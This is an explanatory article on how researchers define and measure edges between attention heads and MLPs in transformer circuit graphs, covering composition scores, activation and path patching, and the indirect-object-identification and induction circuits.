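# How edges are defined in circuit graphs of transformer models

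## What a circuit graph is and what an edge can mean

A circuit graph shows components of a neural network joined by arrows, each of which stands for some connection between two components. The network is nearly always a transformer, the architecture of GPT-2, Llama and most other language models. Circuit graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, a field which tries to explain how a trained model computes its output by examining its internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time, such as how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

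In a circuit graph, the nodes are parts of the model and the edges are arrows between them. A circuit is a subgraph that someone proposes as the part of the model responsible for one behaviour (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes edges as directed connections that represent the flow or transformation of information. This definition is reasonable, but it gives no way of finding an edge. For that, a researcher needs an edge rule, which is a procedure for deciding from some kind of evidence about the model which nodes to join and how strongly. Two edge rules can produce different graphs of the same model without either being wrong, because they may measure different things.

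### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It holds one vector for each token position. Each vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and a stack of layers then updates it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much circuit research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

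Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix converts the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix converts the vector at that position and at every earlier one into a key. Scaling and a softmax turn the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one across the positions. The value matrix converts each position's vector into a value, the head averages the values using the attention weights, and the output matrix maps this average back to the size of the model's vectors. The queries and keys therefore determine where a head attends, while the values and output matrix determine what it carries over. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division in its description of the head.

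An earlier component can therefore alter a head through three separate inputs, the queries, keys and values. A change in the queries or keys changes the attention weights, while a change in the values changes what the head copies. An MLP has only one input, and it applies a matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix to each position separately.

Neither heads nor MLPs overwrite the vector at a position. They add their output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it takes the sum as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output. If x₀ is the embedding, aₖ the summed output of the heads in layer k, and mₖ the output of that layer's MLP, the stream after layer n is

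xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating its heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, so aₖ is itself a sum with one term per head.

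This is why almost every component in a transformer can connect to every later one. A head in layer 9 takes in the whole sum, which includes the output of a head in layer 2, so the layers between don't have to pass that output on. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later component's input matrix, which they define for any pair of layers, however far apart.

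A possible connection may have no effect. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a head works in a subspace of perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use disjoint subspaces and never interact. A component in between may also erase an earlier output by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

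The additive picture also needs a small correction, because the model normalises the stream before a component reads it, and the scaling factor depends on the entire sum. The terms are separable only if one holds that factor fixed. Holding it fixed seems a tolerable approximation in most cases. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that patching a single component of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla changed the final scale only slightly. They warn that the approximation may fail when one sets the output of components in the last few layers to zero, since those layers contribute most of the final scale.

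### A task, a pair of prompts and a patch

Much of the work on circuits uses a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

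Their main measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns some probability to words that are neither name. The logit difference is unaffected by those words, since it compares only the two names.

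To find out which components make that choice, a researcher needs a second prompt that lacks the decisive detail. The usual names are clean and corrupted prompt:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"

The corrupted sentence follows the method of Wang and colleagues, who replaced the original names with three unrelated ones. No name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer, but its grammar and length stay the same.

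In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs the clean prompt again with one node's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. Everything after that node computes as usual. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one. Patching head A lowers it to 2.1, so the patch effect of A is 2.1 − 3.5 = −1.4, or about 41% of the gap between the two runs. Patching head B gives 3.4, an effect of −0.1, so B hardly matters for this pair. Patching head C gives 4.3, an effect of +0.8, so C normally works against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found heads like C. When they replaced what heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, counting from zero) contribute directly to the output, the logit difference rose sharply.

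The effect of patching a node depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the node. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give an example in which the names Alice, Bob, Alice are replaced with Charlie, David, Charlie, so the repetition stays in the same position. A head that only signals which position holds the repeated name should produce roughly the same output on both prompts, so patching it would have little effect, whereas using three different names in the corrupted prompt would remove the signal. Prompt pairs are also hard to build for less regular behaviours. Li and Janson point out that adding the word "not" to a sentence shifts every later token by one place, so a patch inserts activations from the wrong words.

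Activation patching measures a node's total effect through all routes to the output, so it does not produce an edge by itself either. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found a head in layer 24 with a large total effect on multiple-choice answers, most of which ran through later heads that select the answer letter. Patching that head alone would show that it matters, but not which later heads depend on it. To test one connection, a researcher has to change what the node sends to one receiver without changing what it sends to the others, as path patching does.

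### Counting the candidate edges

Because the residual stream is a sum, the graph can omit it. Li and Janson give each component the outputs of all earlier components as separate inputs. Their graph has 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs, the embedding and the final output. They report 156, which is the count without the embedding and the output.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed one another, so an edge between heads always goes from a lower layer to a higher one. With L layers there are ½L(L − 1) pairs of different layers, and with H heads per layer each pair of layers contains H² pairs of heads. Each pair of heads has three edges, because the later head has separate query, key and value inputs. For GPT-2 small this gives

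3 × ½ × L(L − 1) × H² = 3 × 66 × 144 = 28,512

edges between heads. The other connections add comparatively few.

| Connection | Formula | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 3 × ½ × L(L − 1) × H² | 28,512 |
| Between a head and an MLP or the embedding | 2 × L(L + 1) × H | 3,744 |
| Among the MLPs and the embedding | ½ × L(L + 1) | 78 |
| Any node to the output | L(H + 1) + 1 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

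Published edge totals vary slightly because researchers define nodes differently. Some make each head's query, key and value a separate node, which adds three edges per head, or 432 in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson regard these extra edges as placeholders, because removing any one of them in effect removes the whole head.

An edge rule has to narrow down these candidate edges. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), for example, starts from the same 28,512 head-to-head edges and keeps 1,051 (under 4%) after a statistical test on the weights.

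### What an arrow between two heads can mean

In a published graph, an arrow from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 8 may represent any of three claims.

An edge between two attention heads can mean that the earlier head could affect the later one. The evidence for this comes from the model's weights. The later head's input matrices respond to the directions in which the earlier head writes, and a composition score measures how strongly. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, the claim is general, but it can't establish that anything passes between the heads on a given sentence.

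A stronger claim is that the earlier head affects the later one, based on an experiment that changed the signal and found a change further on. This evidence is causal, but it is specific to the prompts, output measure and replacement value used, and it depends on the state of the rest of the model. For example, Wang and colleagues found "Backup Name Mover Heads" in GPT-2 small, which do not normally copy the correct name to the output but start to when the heads that usually do so are knocked out. An experiment on the intact model would miss most of what these heads can do.

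An edge may also mean only that two heads vary together. Across many prompts, when the activation or patch effect of one is high, that of the other tends to be high too. A common cause can produce this. For example, heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small both copy the correct name in the IOI task, and the same group of earlier heads shapes the queries of both, so one would expect them to rise and fall together. But they are in the same layer, so neither can affect the other. Partial correlation is an attempt to remove such shared influences by calculation.

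Neuroscientists draw the same distinctions for brains and have standard names for them. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* (2025) lists structural, functional and effective connectivity as the three principal modes. Structural connectivity is the anatomical wiring, such as white matter tracts, and corresponds to edges that come from a transformer's weights. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between two neural systems. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, a 2013 review, stresses that functional connectivity implies nothing about what caused the dependence. Effective connectivity is the influence one system has on another, and corresponds to an edge found by intervention. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* (2009) adds that anatomy constrains effective connectivity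 without determining it, which also holds fairly well for transformers.

The analogy is loose in two places. Two brain regions either have an axon between them or don't, while the residual stream gives every pair of components in different layers some path, so "structural" edges in a transformer are a matter of degree and need a threshold. The evidence for influence also differs. The 2025 paper treats effective connectivity as the wiring plus a model of how the nodes behave, and checks the result by comparing simulated activity with recordings. In a transformer, anyone with the weights can test influence by overwriting an activation and running the model again.

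"Edge" has another meaning in this literature that is easily confused with these. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, call the attention weight from one token position to another within a single head an "attention edge". They studied how models link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the identity associated with it. In two or three heads per model, they cut the edges from the identity's tokens to the item's tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and the measured strength of the association fell by 9 to 23%. These edges join tokens within a head, whereas the edges in a circuit graph join components, and a head with all its attention weights is a single node.

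### The nodes limit the edges

An edge rule can only find connections between nodes, and a transformer has no fixed list of nodes. Li and Janson note that many graphs represent the same model faithfully. At one extreme, each addition and multiplication could be a node, which would give the graph at least as many nodes as the model has parameters. Attention heads and MLPs are a convenient middle level, though using them has a drawback.

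If a whole head is one node, the graph cannot show where in the sentence the head acts. This matters in the IOI circuit because some heads detect the repeated name at its second mention, while others act at the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore used a head at a token position as the node. Their circuit has 26 heads and covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs. This level of detail greatly increases the number of candidate edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 on average for IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and over 25 million in Llama-3-8B. The size of the graph also changes with the length of the prompt.

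The residual stream at one layer and position can also be a node. Patching it tests whether the information needed for the answer is present at that position by that layer. The patch can't show which head wrote the information, because the node combines everything earlier components wrote there. A graph made only of such nodes can't include an edge between two heads.

Leaving components out has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs when they traced the IOI circuit. In early tests, the model could still do the task when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. So the MLPs do something the task needs, which a graph of attention heads cannot show. Their path patching also let signals pass through MLPs between heads, so an edge that looks direct in their graph may pass through an MLP.

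Heads may also be too coarse. A single head or neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so an edge between two heads doesn't show which concept it carries. One alternative is to use learned features as nodes. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations, re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction becomes a candidate node. Barez and colleagues observe that work with features tends to explain the model's decision on one particular input, while work with heads and MLPs tends to look for the components behind a capability across a whole dataset. Features allow much finer edges, but they come from a second training run, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a known problem with the method. Two researchers who apply the same edge rule to the same model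 may therefore start from different nodes.

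## Edges read from the weights

Researchers can look for edges between attention heads without running the model, by measuring how much a later head reads from the directions an earlier head writes to. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure this overlap, and most later work on weight-based edges builds on it.

### One score for each input of a head

An attention head has query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O. In GPT-2 small, Q, K and V each map a 768-dimensional vector from the residual stream to 64 dimensions, and O maps 64 dimensions back to 768. Before scaling and the softmax, the attention score from position i to position j is xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the head's input vectors at those positions. The product QᵀK, known as the QK matrix, therefore determines where the head attends. The head copies OVxⱼ from position j, so the product OV determines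 what it writes. Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because each maps through the head's 64 dimensions.

Let head 1 be the earlier head and head 2 the later one. Three scores measure how far head 2's queries, keys and values respond to what head 1 writes:

- Query composition: ‖QK₂ᵀ · OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- Key composition: ‖QK₂ · OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- Value composition: ‖OV₂ · OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

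The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Under value composition, the two heads act like a single head whose OV matrix is OV₂OV₁.

An earlier head writes at every position, so its output can enter both the queries and the keys of a later head at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* proves that the score for this double route never exceeds the score for the query route or the key route alone. In GPT-2 small, the double-route score is at most 35% of the smaller of those two scores, so three edges per pair of heads are enough.

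Key composition explains the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and, some lines later, "Mary" again, the head predicts "Smith". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in the second layer of a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs.

1. At "Smith", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about "Mary" into the stream.
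2. The second-layer head computes its keys from the stream, so its key at "Smith" now contains information about "Mary". This step is the key composition.
3. At the second "Mary", the second-layer head's query matches that key, and the head attends to "Smith".
4. The head's OV matrix copies "Smith" to the current position and raises its logit.

Without the first-layer head, the key at "Smith" would describe only "Smith", and the query for "Mary" would not match it. This connection appeared in the weights as high key-composition scores between one first-layer head and the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues also checked that the heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics can't help.

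The first diagram of the scores was wrong because the code had reordered the matrices inside the product, which preserves eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram kept the main connection and added some others, which show that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### What the score measures

The same formula works for any component that writes to the stream and any later one that reads from it. In *The Communication Map*, Richard Zhe Wang (not the Wang of the IOI study) calls the general version the coupling coefficient:

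C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The earlier component writes through the matrix W, and the later one reads through the matrix R. For two heads, C is the composition score. An MLP neuron reads along one vector and writes along another, so for two neurons C is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector.

A singular value decomposition makes the formula easier to interpret. It splits a matrix into orthogonal input directions, orthogonal output directions and a gain for each. Let pₖ be the share of the reader's total squared gain on its k-th input direction, qₗ the writer's share on its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ the angle between the two. Then

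C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

with the sum over all pairs of directions. Since the p's sum to one and so do the q's, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the directions in which the writer writes most strongly are also the ones the reader amplifies most.

For example, in a two-dimensional stream, a writer might have a gain of 3 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. Its squared gains are then 9 and 1, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A reader with gains of 2 and 1 along the same axes has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The cosine is 1 for matching axes and 0 otherwise, so C² = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and C is 0.86. Rotating the reader by 90 degrees lines up its larger gain with the writer's smaller one, so C² falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and C to 0.51. At 45 degrees every squared cosine is 0.5, so C² is also 0.5.

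The value at 45 degrees is also the chance level. Rotating either side at random gives an expected C² of exactly 1/d, whatever the gains, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. For GPT-2 small that is 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

Scores between heads stay small even when the heads align perfectly. Two heads that use exactly the same 64 directions with equal gains have C² = 1/64, so C = 0.125. C reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance for the same two heads.

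### A census of whole models

Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices. Richard Wang instead derives the spread as well as the mean, keeping each side's gains and randomising only its orientation. The variance has a closed form:

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σpₖ² − 1/d) × (Σqₗ² − 1/d)

The more evenly a head distributes its gain, the less its score varies under rotation. A pair's z-score is its C² minus 1/d, divided by the score's standard deviation under rotation. The study calls pairs with z of at least 2 "super-coupled" and pairs with z of −2 or below "avoidant", meaning their directions are closer to orthogonal than expected by chance.

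The census covers seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It takes in heads, MLP neurons, and the embedding and output matrices, which comes to about 630 million candidate pairs in GPT-2 small. The shares of head pairs above and below chance are as follows:

| Model | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
|---|---|---|---|
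| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

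Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of a trained model's head pairs are far from chance. Training produces this pattern, which is almost absent in untrained models. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key-composition pairs were above chance after 1,000 training steps and none were below. The avoidant pairs mostly appeared later. It is not known why value composition has more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones.

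I would be careful with the 70–89%, though.

A pair can be far from chance in this sense and still be only weakly connected. For heads 4.7 and 8.10 of GPT-2 small, the study reports a z-score of 15.7, on a scale where two heads with no overlap would score −36. One standard deviation is therefore 1/36 of the chance level, so a z-score of 15.7 means that C² is about 1.4 times chance, or that C is roughly 0.043 when chance is 0.036. A pair counts as "super-coupled" once its C² is only 6% above chance. The census shows that training rarely leaves two heads at a random angle, which is a much weaker claim than saying that most pairs communicate.

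To draw edges, Richard Wang uses a stricter comparison, which compares each score only with scores for the same kind of composition at the same distance in layers. The procedure subtracts the group's median, divides by a robust estimate of its spread, and sets the cut-off so that the expected share of false edges is at most 5%. This leaves the 1,051 edges in GPT-2 small. Using an ordinary mean and standard deviation instead removes 61% of the edges, because the strongest scores inflate the spread. The rule also depends on real connections being rare within each group. It selects no edges from the token embedding, for example, because nearly every head reads it.

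### Communities and what their removal tests

In the resulting graph, a standard clustering algorithm divides 133 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five communities, each of which spans at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the IOI circuit. These seven heads stayed together in all ten runs of the algorithm with different random seeds. In the graph, head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, is also the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head. Elhage and colleagues' account predicts this connection, which the procedure was not designed to look for.

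Richard Wang then tested whether this community carries out in-context copying. Each prompt had 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that copies predicts the second block much better than the first, and the difference in loss between the blocks is the "induction gain". The ablation replaced each head's averaged value vector with its mean over the test prompts, so the head still wrote a constant but no longer passed on information about the input. Ablating the 30 heads eliminated 94.7% of the gain in GPT-2 small, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer eliminated 2–3%.

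| Model | Community size | Five induction heads | Whole community | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
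| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100% mean that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. The most interesting result is in GPT-2 medium, where ablating only the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour has little effect, but ablating the community around them does matter. The map therefore includes important heads that a search by behaviour would have missed. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because ablating random heads does nearly as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that the layer-matched controls had to share 222 of their 443 heads with it. The size-matched controls avoid this overlap but don't match the layers.

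These ablations test groups of heads and stop each head's signal to every receiver at once, so they can't confirm any single edge in the map. The controls were random sets of heads, and the study reports no ablation of the other four communities for comparison. Grouping heads by similar activations might give much the same boundary.

A smaller experiment with neurons comes closer to testing the edge scores. Richard Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their coupling into the five induction heads and ablated the top 1,000 (2.7% of all its neurons). This removed 19.5% of the induction gain, while ablating random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. Ablating only the top 100 removed under 1%. The scores seem to pick out relevant neurons, though each contributes little.

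### Deleting two dimensions of the stream

The study also uses the couplings to look for directions that the whole model shares. It sums how strongly each direction of the stream couples to every head's four matrices and to the embedding and output matrices, and keeps the ten directions with the highest totals. From these it selects the two that couple most strongly to position relative to token identity, since induction depends on where tokens occur. It then removes these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the output.

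Deleting the directions read from the weights removed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting random pairs of dimensions removed at most 3%. In GPT-2 small, deleting the directions from the weights removed 92.3% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). Deleting the two directions along which activations vary most removed 87.4% but raised the loss by 7.0 nats, so the directions from the weights were much more selective.

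The results for the three Pythia models are less convincing. Their loss on ordinary text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. The deletion left these models with little ability to predict text, so it is unsurprising that they lost copying too. Pythia also has no position matrix to read from the weights, so Richard Wang had to estimate one from activations.

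### Narrow channels inside a head

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had less success with the plain composition score. They found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that interact in the IOI task did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They attribute this to the score averaging over all 64 of a head's directions, when the head may send a signal through only one or two of them.

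This dilution can be large because C², a head's squared score, is the average of its separate directions' squared scores, weighted by their squared gains. Suppose one direction has 2% of the writer's squared gain and a squared score ten times chance, while the rest are exactly at chance. The head's squared score is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 times chance, which is easy to overlook.

Merullo and colleagues split each OV matrix into its 64 rank-one components and scored them separately. They looked at the "inhibition heads" 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which make the name mover 9.9 attend less to the repeated name. In each inhibition head, a single component dominated the query composition with 9.9. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, had value composition with the inhibition heads through two components.

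To test these channels, they set one component's gain to zero and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Zeroing the top-scoring component of a single head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though zeroing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they instead kept only one component in every inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 if they kept the top-scoring component, and to 0.04 if they kept the one with the largest gain. So the direction in which a head writes most strongly need not be the one that matters to a particular receiver.

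When Merullo and colleagues replaced head 8.10's output with a point along its channel, they could make head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of which name was correct. The channel therefore carries a position in the sentence rather than a name.

They found no such dominant component for key composition between head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, even though *The Communication Map* ranks 4.11 first for that connection using the undivided score. The two findings are compatible. An induction head has to match any token with its earlier occurrence, which probably requires many directions, and a signal spread over many directions raises the total score without any one component standing out. Splitting a head into components may therefore hide broad channels, although it helps with narrow ones.

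In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) change the score by comparing the 64-dimensional subspace in which one head writes with the subspace from which a later head forms its queries, ignoring how strongly each head scales directions within its subspace. The comparison uses principal angles. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, the second is the angle between the closest pair orthogonal to those, and so on. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. It ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 64 for identical ones, and would be about 5.3 for two random subspaces in GPT-2 small.

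Ignoring the gains prevents a few strong directions from dominating the result, but it also makes a direction that a head barely uses count as much as its main one. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank head pairs only in GPT-2 small, show the top twenty and leave out the MLPs, so their ranking covers much less than the communication map.

### Permitted channels and used ones

A connection can score highly even if a given task hardly uses it. When Merullo and colleagues searched for further inputs to head 9.9, head 8.3 had the strongest composition with it, but removing the component responsible changed the attention difference on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. They suspect that 8.3 points 9.9 towards words that would fit the current context, but their interventions on ordinary text gave inconsistent results and did not establish what the connection does.

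There is some evidence that strongly aligned components tend to interact. In GPT-2 small, Richard Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons with a cosine of at least 0.5 between one neuron's write vector and the other's read vector, where none would be expected by chance. On natural text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But activations are needed to determine whether a signal passes between two components on a particular prompt, for instance by splitting an attention score into the contributions of earlier heads.

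A low score can also be misleading, because one head may influence another through an MLP between them. The MLP is non-linear, so this influence cannot be calculated by simply multiplying the weights.

Many newer models, including Pythia, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The rotation sits between Q and K, so no single QK matrix applies at all distances between tokens. Merullo and colleagues regard this as a barrier to computing query- and key-composition scores. The formula in *The Communication Map* leaves the rotation out, so its query- and key-composition scores for Pythia are exact only for a token attending to itself.

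Layer normalisation is a smaller problem. Before a component reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. One can build the subtraction and the constants into the reading matrix in advance, so only the division depends on the input. The division rescales everything a component reads at one position by the same factor, which does not change the ranking of that component's inputs. But it affects the strength of a path through several layers, because each layer has its own factor. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

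Unequal activation sizes are a more serious problem. Doubling a head's OV matrix doubles the signal that later heads receive but leaves C unchanged, because the formula divides by the norm. C also treats all input directions as equally likely, but real activations are very uneven. In GPT-Neo-125M, a single dimension accounts for 43% of the stream's variance. C can therefore overweight high-gain directions that real text rarely activates and underweight low-gain directions that carry a large signal.

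## Edges tested by replacing a connection

A researcher can measure how much a signal between two components matters on a real sentence by replacing the signal on that one connection while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Wang and colleagues introduced this technique, called path patching, in their study of the IOI task.

### Path patching step by step

Path patching uses the same clean and corrupted prompts as activation patching, but it changes only what one receiver gets from the sender. In its simplest form it has four steps:

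1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store what the sender writes to the residual stream.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what the sender writes there.
3. Run the clean prompt again. At the receiver, subtract the sender's clean output from the input and add its corrupted output.
4. Let the receiver and everything after it compute as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference.

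To test an edge, the researcher replaces the sender's clean output a with its corrupted output a′ in the receiver's normal input x, so the edited input is x − a + a′. The sender's output can be subtracted because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If the receiver is an attention head, the researcher can edit the input to its queries, keys or values separately, which tests the three edges between a pair of heads one at a time.

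The version that Wang and colleagues used takes four runs. The first two store the activations on each prompt. The third holds every head except the sender at its clean output, recomputes the MLPs, and stores the receiver's resulting query, key or value. The fourth repeats the clean run with this stored activation inserted. Because the third run recomputes the MLPs, an edge can pass through an MLP. Holding the MLPs fixed as well would give the same result as the subtraction.

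The effect of one edge differs from the sender's total effect. For example, suppose head A writes to head B, and both write to the output. A writes 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and B writes 1.5 times what it receives from A. The output is the sum of what A and B write.

| Who receives A's corrupted value | From A | From B | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
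| The output only | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| B only | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| B and the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

A's direct effect on the output is −2. Its total effect, which activation patching would measure, is −5. The two edge effects add up to the total here only because every step is linear. If the output could not rise above 4, the edge effects would be −1 and −2 and the total effect would be −4, so the edge effects would sum to only three quarters of the total. Transformers contain many non-linear steps, so edge effects need not sum to the sender's total effect.

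The score for the edge from A to B also depends on what happens after B. Only B receives the changed signal from A, but B's new output reaches every later component that takes it as input. An edge can therefore score low because A has little effect on B, or because B has little effect on the rest of the model.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the output, averaged the effect over more than 200 prompt pairs, and then searched for the heads that influence the ones they had found.

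| Receiver | Input tested | Senders with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (name movers), 10.7 and 11.10 (negative effect) |
| Name movers | Queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (inhibition heads) |
| Inhibition heads | Values | Two heads that detect repeated tokens, two induction heads |
| Induction heads | Keys | 4.11 and 2.2 (previous-token heads) |

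The last row agrees with the key-composition scores, which also point to 4.11.

Wang and colleagues tested only the query inputs of the name movers, because these heads seemed to copy names without much processing and the correct name comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about the task. This shortcut is sensible, but an edge missing from the diagram may be one they never tested.

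Their diagram also joins groups of heads. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) needed edges between individual components for *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, so they connected every member of one group to every member of the next. With the MLPs included, this produced 1,041 edges. Some of those edges are probably superfluous, because a large effect on a group of receivers doesn't establish that each receiver matters.

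### Testing whole paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths from the input to the output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁, one replaces only the innermost x with another input x′:

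output = f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that supposedly matter. The researcher gives every other path a different input and measures how much the output changes. To calculate the "proportion explained", the researcher divides the average change under the hypothesis by the average change when no path counts as important, then subtracts the result from one. The proportion is negative if the first average is larger than the second.

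Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to check the standard account of induction, in which a first-layer head passes the identity of the previous token to a later head. Their model had two attention layers and no MLPs. Head 0.0 attended to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. Under the minimal hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values depended only on the token at the relevant position, and their keys depended only on head 0.0. As a baseline, they fed random text to every path through the induction heads.

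| Restricted input | Minimal hypothesis | Refined hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The refined hypothesis also let the queries and values use information that first-layer heads had read from the same token. This helped a lot, because some first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token. The refined hypothesis for the keys allowed more heads but only the immediately preceding token, and it barely improved.

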